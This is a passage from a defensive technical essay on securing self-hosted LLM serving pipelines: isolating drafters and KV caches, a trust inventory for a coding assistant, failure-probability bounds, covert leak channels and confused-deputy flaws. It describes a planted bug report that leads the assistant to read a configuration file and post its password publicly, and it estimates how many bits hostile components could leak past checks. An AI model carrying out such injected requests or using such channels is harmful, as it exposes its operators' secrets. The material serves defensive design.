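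A signature identifies the process that released a package but doesn't show that the package is safe. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, which thieves could copy, but a hijacked release process can still produce valid signatures under the new method. Customers get better protection by pinning a reviewed version, as with tools, but they then have to review security updates promptly.

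### Running parts in separate processes

Splitting OpenSSH into two processes caused no noticeable slowdown. In a language-model pipeline, the slowdown depends on how much data the parts exchange. The following estimates assume a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

A drafter that sends five token IDs per round transfers only about 20 bytes. Sending a probability for each of 150,000 tokens at all five positions would require 1.5 megabytes, which would take 0.03 milliseconds to transfer. A drafter like EAGLE-3 also needs hidden states from three of the target's layers. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer, these add about 25 kilobytes per token, which takes less time to transfer.

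Coordination probably adds more overhead than copying. If each handover between processes takes 0.1 milliseconds, two handovers add about 1% to a 19-millisecond round and 4% to a 5-millisecond round. The processes may also have to take turns on the GPU, and the engine can no longer schedule drafting and verification as one piece of work.

A cache store moves far more data. At the size measured for Qwen3-8B, the keys and values for 10,000 tokens take up about 1.4 gigabytes, so copying them takes roughly 30 milliseconds. Verifying their MACs at 5 gigabytes per second per core would take another 280 milliseconds on one core, or 35 on eight. Using the cache is still worthwhile if recomputing the keys and values takes longer. A retriever is the easiest part to separate, because it returns only a few pages of text.

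Speed is therefore only part of the reason many engines keep the drafter and cache manager in the target model's process. Sharing GPU memory is also simpler to program, and running them separately would require a carefully designed interface for each new drafting method. Oligo Security blames a culture in which "performance is king" and projects quickly borrow each other's code.

Many engines use several processes, but mainly to spread work across processors and machines. If those processes trust every message they receive, the split gives little protection and can give attackers another way in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes such a case in LMCache, software that stores KV caches. If its separate cache server listened on an address that other machines could reach, an attacker could run code on it without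 logging in, and no fix existed at the time of the report. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the remote computation server of llama.cpp, a program for running open models.

A useful split needs a narrow interface, as in OpenSSH. For example, the engine should accept only a short list of token numbers from the drafter's process.

### Inventory of a coding assistant

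Suppose a software company runs a coding assistant on its own GPU servers, using an open model. It buys the gateway, search program, cache store and drafter from outside suppliers. It wants three properties:

- Integrity: every reply follows the target model's probabilities for the developer's request and the genuine documents supplied with it, and no action outside the policy runs.
- Confidentiality: source code and prompts stay inside the company.
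- Availability: every reply arrives within 15 seconds.

The company applies the strongest practical measures from the earlier sections. The search program and drafter run in separate processes without network access, and the company has enough GPUs to operate without the cache or drafter. For each property, the table marks each part as "in" or "out" of the TCB.

| Part | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability | Check relied on | Residual influence |
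|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway operator | Out | Out | In | An attested relay in a TEE | Sees sizes, timing and account details; can refuse requests |
| Search program | Out | Out | Out | A MAC and version for each passage; a time limit, after which the assistant continues without documents | Chooses which genuine passages the model reads |
| Prefix-cache store | Out | Out | Out | Complete cache keys, encryption and MACs; recomputation if they fail | Chooses between a hit and a miss; sees sizes, timing and repeated use |
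| Drafter | Out | Out | Out | The target model draws its own token at every position; a time limit | Affects speed, rounding and the number of tokens per round |
| Target model | In | In | In | The tool monitor, for actions only | Writes any text and takes any action the policy permits |
| Tool monitor | In | In | In | Review and testing before use | Can permit or refuse any action |
| Tokenizer and template | In | In | In | Comparison with reviewed copies | Anything the reviewers missed |
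| Serving engine and weight loader | In | In | In | Review, and hashes of approved versions | Full control over prompts and replies |
| Keys and policy files | In | In | In | Restricted access and review of changes | Can make forgeries valid or harmful actions permissible |

All four outside suppliers are out of the TCB for integrity and confidentiality. The serving engine is still inside, and it is large, changes often and has a record of serious flaws. The company would probably gain more from shrinking the engine than from improving the drafter's check.

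If the target model writes a function with a security hole, the monitor will allow the edit, and the company has to rely on tests and human review to find the hole.

These entries also depend on where the company installs each part. If it installed a gateway package like LiteLLM 1.107.0 in the same Python environment as the tool monitor, the malware would start whenever the monitor did. The gateway's supplier would then be back in the TCB for all three properties.

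### Adding up failures, leaks and delays

If several checks can each fail with a small probability, the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This is called the union bound, and it holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the coding assistant handles a million requests, each loading 625 cached blocks of 16 tokens. If a hostile store forges every block and guesses its MAC, it makes 625 million attempts. With a 128-bit MAC, the chance that any forgery passes is at most 625 million divided by 2¹²⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. With a 32-bit MAC, the bound is about 15%.

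A failure rate of one in a million per check can be far too high. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check accept a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. If each of a million requests contains one wrong product, the union bound on the chance of accepting at least one is 95%, and the actual chance could reach 61% if the checks are independent. Forty rounds reduce the bound to about one in a million for all the requests together.

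The sum is a guarantee only if each probability holds against an attacker. At the 2.7% rate measured for Kairos, the company could expect about 27 of 1,000 similar attacks to succeed, but a new kind of attack might succeed every time.

The sum must also include the chance that the trusted parts fail. If the company estimates a 1% chance per year that a malicious package enters its serving engine, that term is so much larger than the MAC's that a longer MAC would make no practical difference.

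A hostile part can leak information even when every check works perfectly, so leaks have to be counted separately. If two parts can send a and b different signals, together they can send at most a × b combinations, so their limits in bits add up. By the limits worked out earlier, the search program can leak up to 78 bits through its choice of passages, and the drafter can leak about 350 bits over 135 rounds, at 2.6 bits each. The total of 428 bits is enough to leak a 256-bit secret key, although an accomplice would have to see both the choice of passages and the size of each round.

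Observers can also combine what they see. The gateway's operator knows which developer sent a request, and the cache store's operator knows when the same text recurs. The two operators could compare times to work out which developers are working on the same file.

Delays add up too. The table shows the time for a 500-token reply if each target-model pass takes 15 milliseconds and the drafter's speed and acceptance rate are the same as in the earlier example.

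| Step | Normal time | Time if the supplier's part is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | 0.05 seconds | 0.2 seconds (the time limit) |
| Processing the prompt | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 seconds without the cache |
| Writing the reply | 2.5 seconds | 9.4 seconds with every proposal rejected |
| Total | About 2.7 seconds | 11 seconds |

The total stays below 15 seconds only if the company has enough GPUs to run all the fallbacks at once. The cache's fallback and the drafter's fallback both use the target model, so spare capacity that is enough for either one alone may not be enough for both.

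LiteLLM reported a failure of this kind in September 2026. A customer's model provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying, while Redis, a data store the gateway used, was unreachable. Because of a bug, the record of failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry, and the Redis outage made the gateway write that record to its log in full. One process grew to 61 gigabytes and the customer's service went down, which would not have happened without both outages.

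### Correct parts that fail together

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer. The operating system let the compiler write to a system folder because the compiler kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging information, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

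The operating system correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to the folder, and the compiler wrote to the file the user named, but neither checked whether the user was entitled to have that file changed. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the user could not have sent output to the billing file because they had no capability for it.

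Crosley describes a similar flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, CVE-2026-84377. Any logged-in user could put their own server's address in a request, and the gateway would send its model provider's key to that server. The gateway's filter blocked a list of dangerous settings, but the list was incomplete and the filter did not check nested settings. AEGIS's fixed list of provider addresses prevents this attack.

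The coding assistant can become a confused deputy too. Suppose its policy lets it read any file in a private project and post comments on a public bug tracker. A stranger files a bug report asking for the contents of a configuration file "to help reproduce the problem". The monitor permits both the read and the comment, and the company password in that file becomes public. To stop this, the monitor has to track where the comment's text came from, as Kairos and CaMeL are designed to do.

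A setting can also mean different things in different components. In the PyNcclPipe flaw, vLLM's developers expected the address they passed to PyTorch, the library vLLM is built on, to restrict connections to a private network. PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network the machine could reach. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers told vLLM's that this was intentional, so vLLM's developers had to add their own restriction.

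Some combinations cost money without affecting the answers. In July 2026, a new version of LiteLLM's gateway began moving system messages from the middle of a conversation to the start before forwarding it to Amazon's Bedrock service. The model still answered correctly, but the changed beginning no longer matched the provider's prompt cache. Among customers who reported the problem, cache hit rates fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold.

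The cache connectors that drop an adapter's identity and the drafter that LaCache reuses as a checker both fail because one part relies on something that another part no longer guarantees. Designers can look for these gaps by listing every assumption behind each "out" in the inventory and naming the part that enforces it. The drafter, for example, can be "out" only if the engine keeps its own copy of each proposal and the operating system blocks the drafter's network access. If no part enforces an assumption, the entry should be "in".
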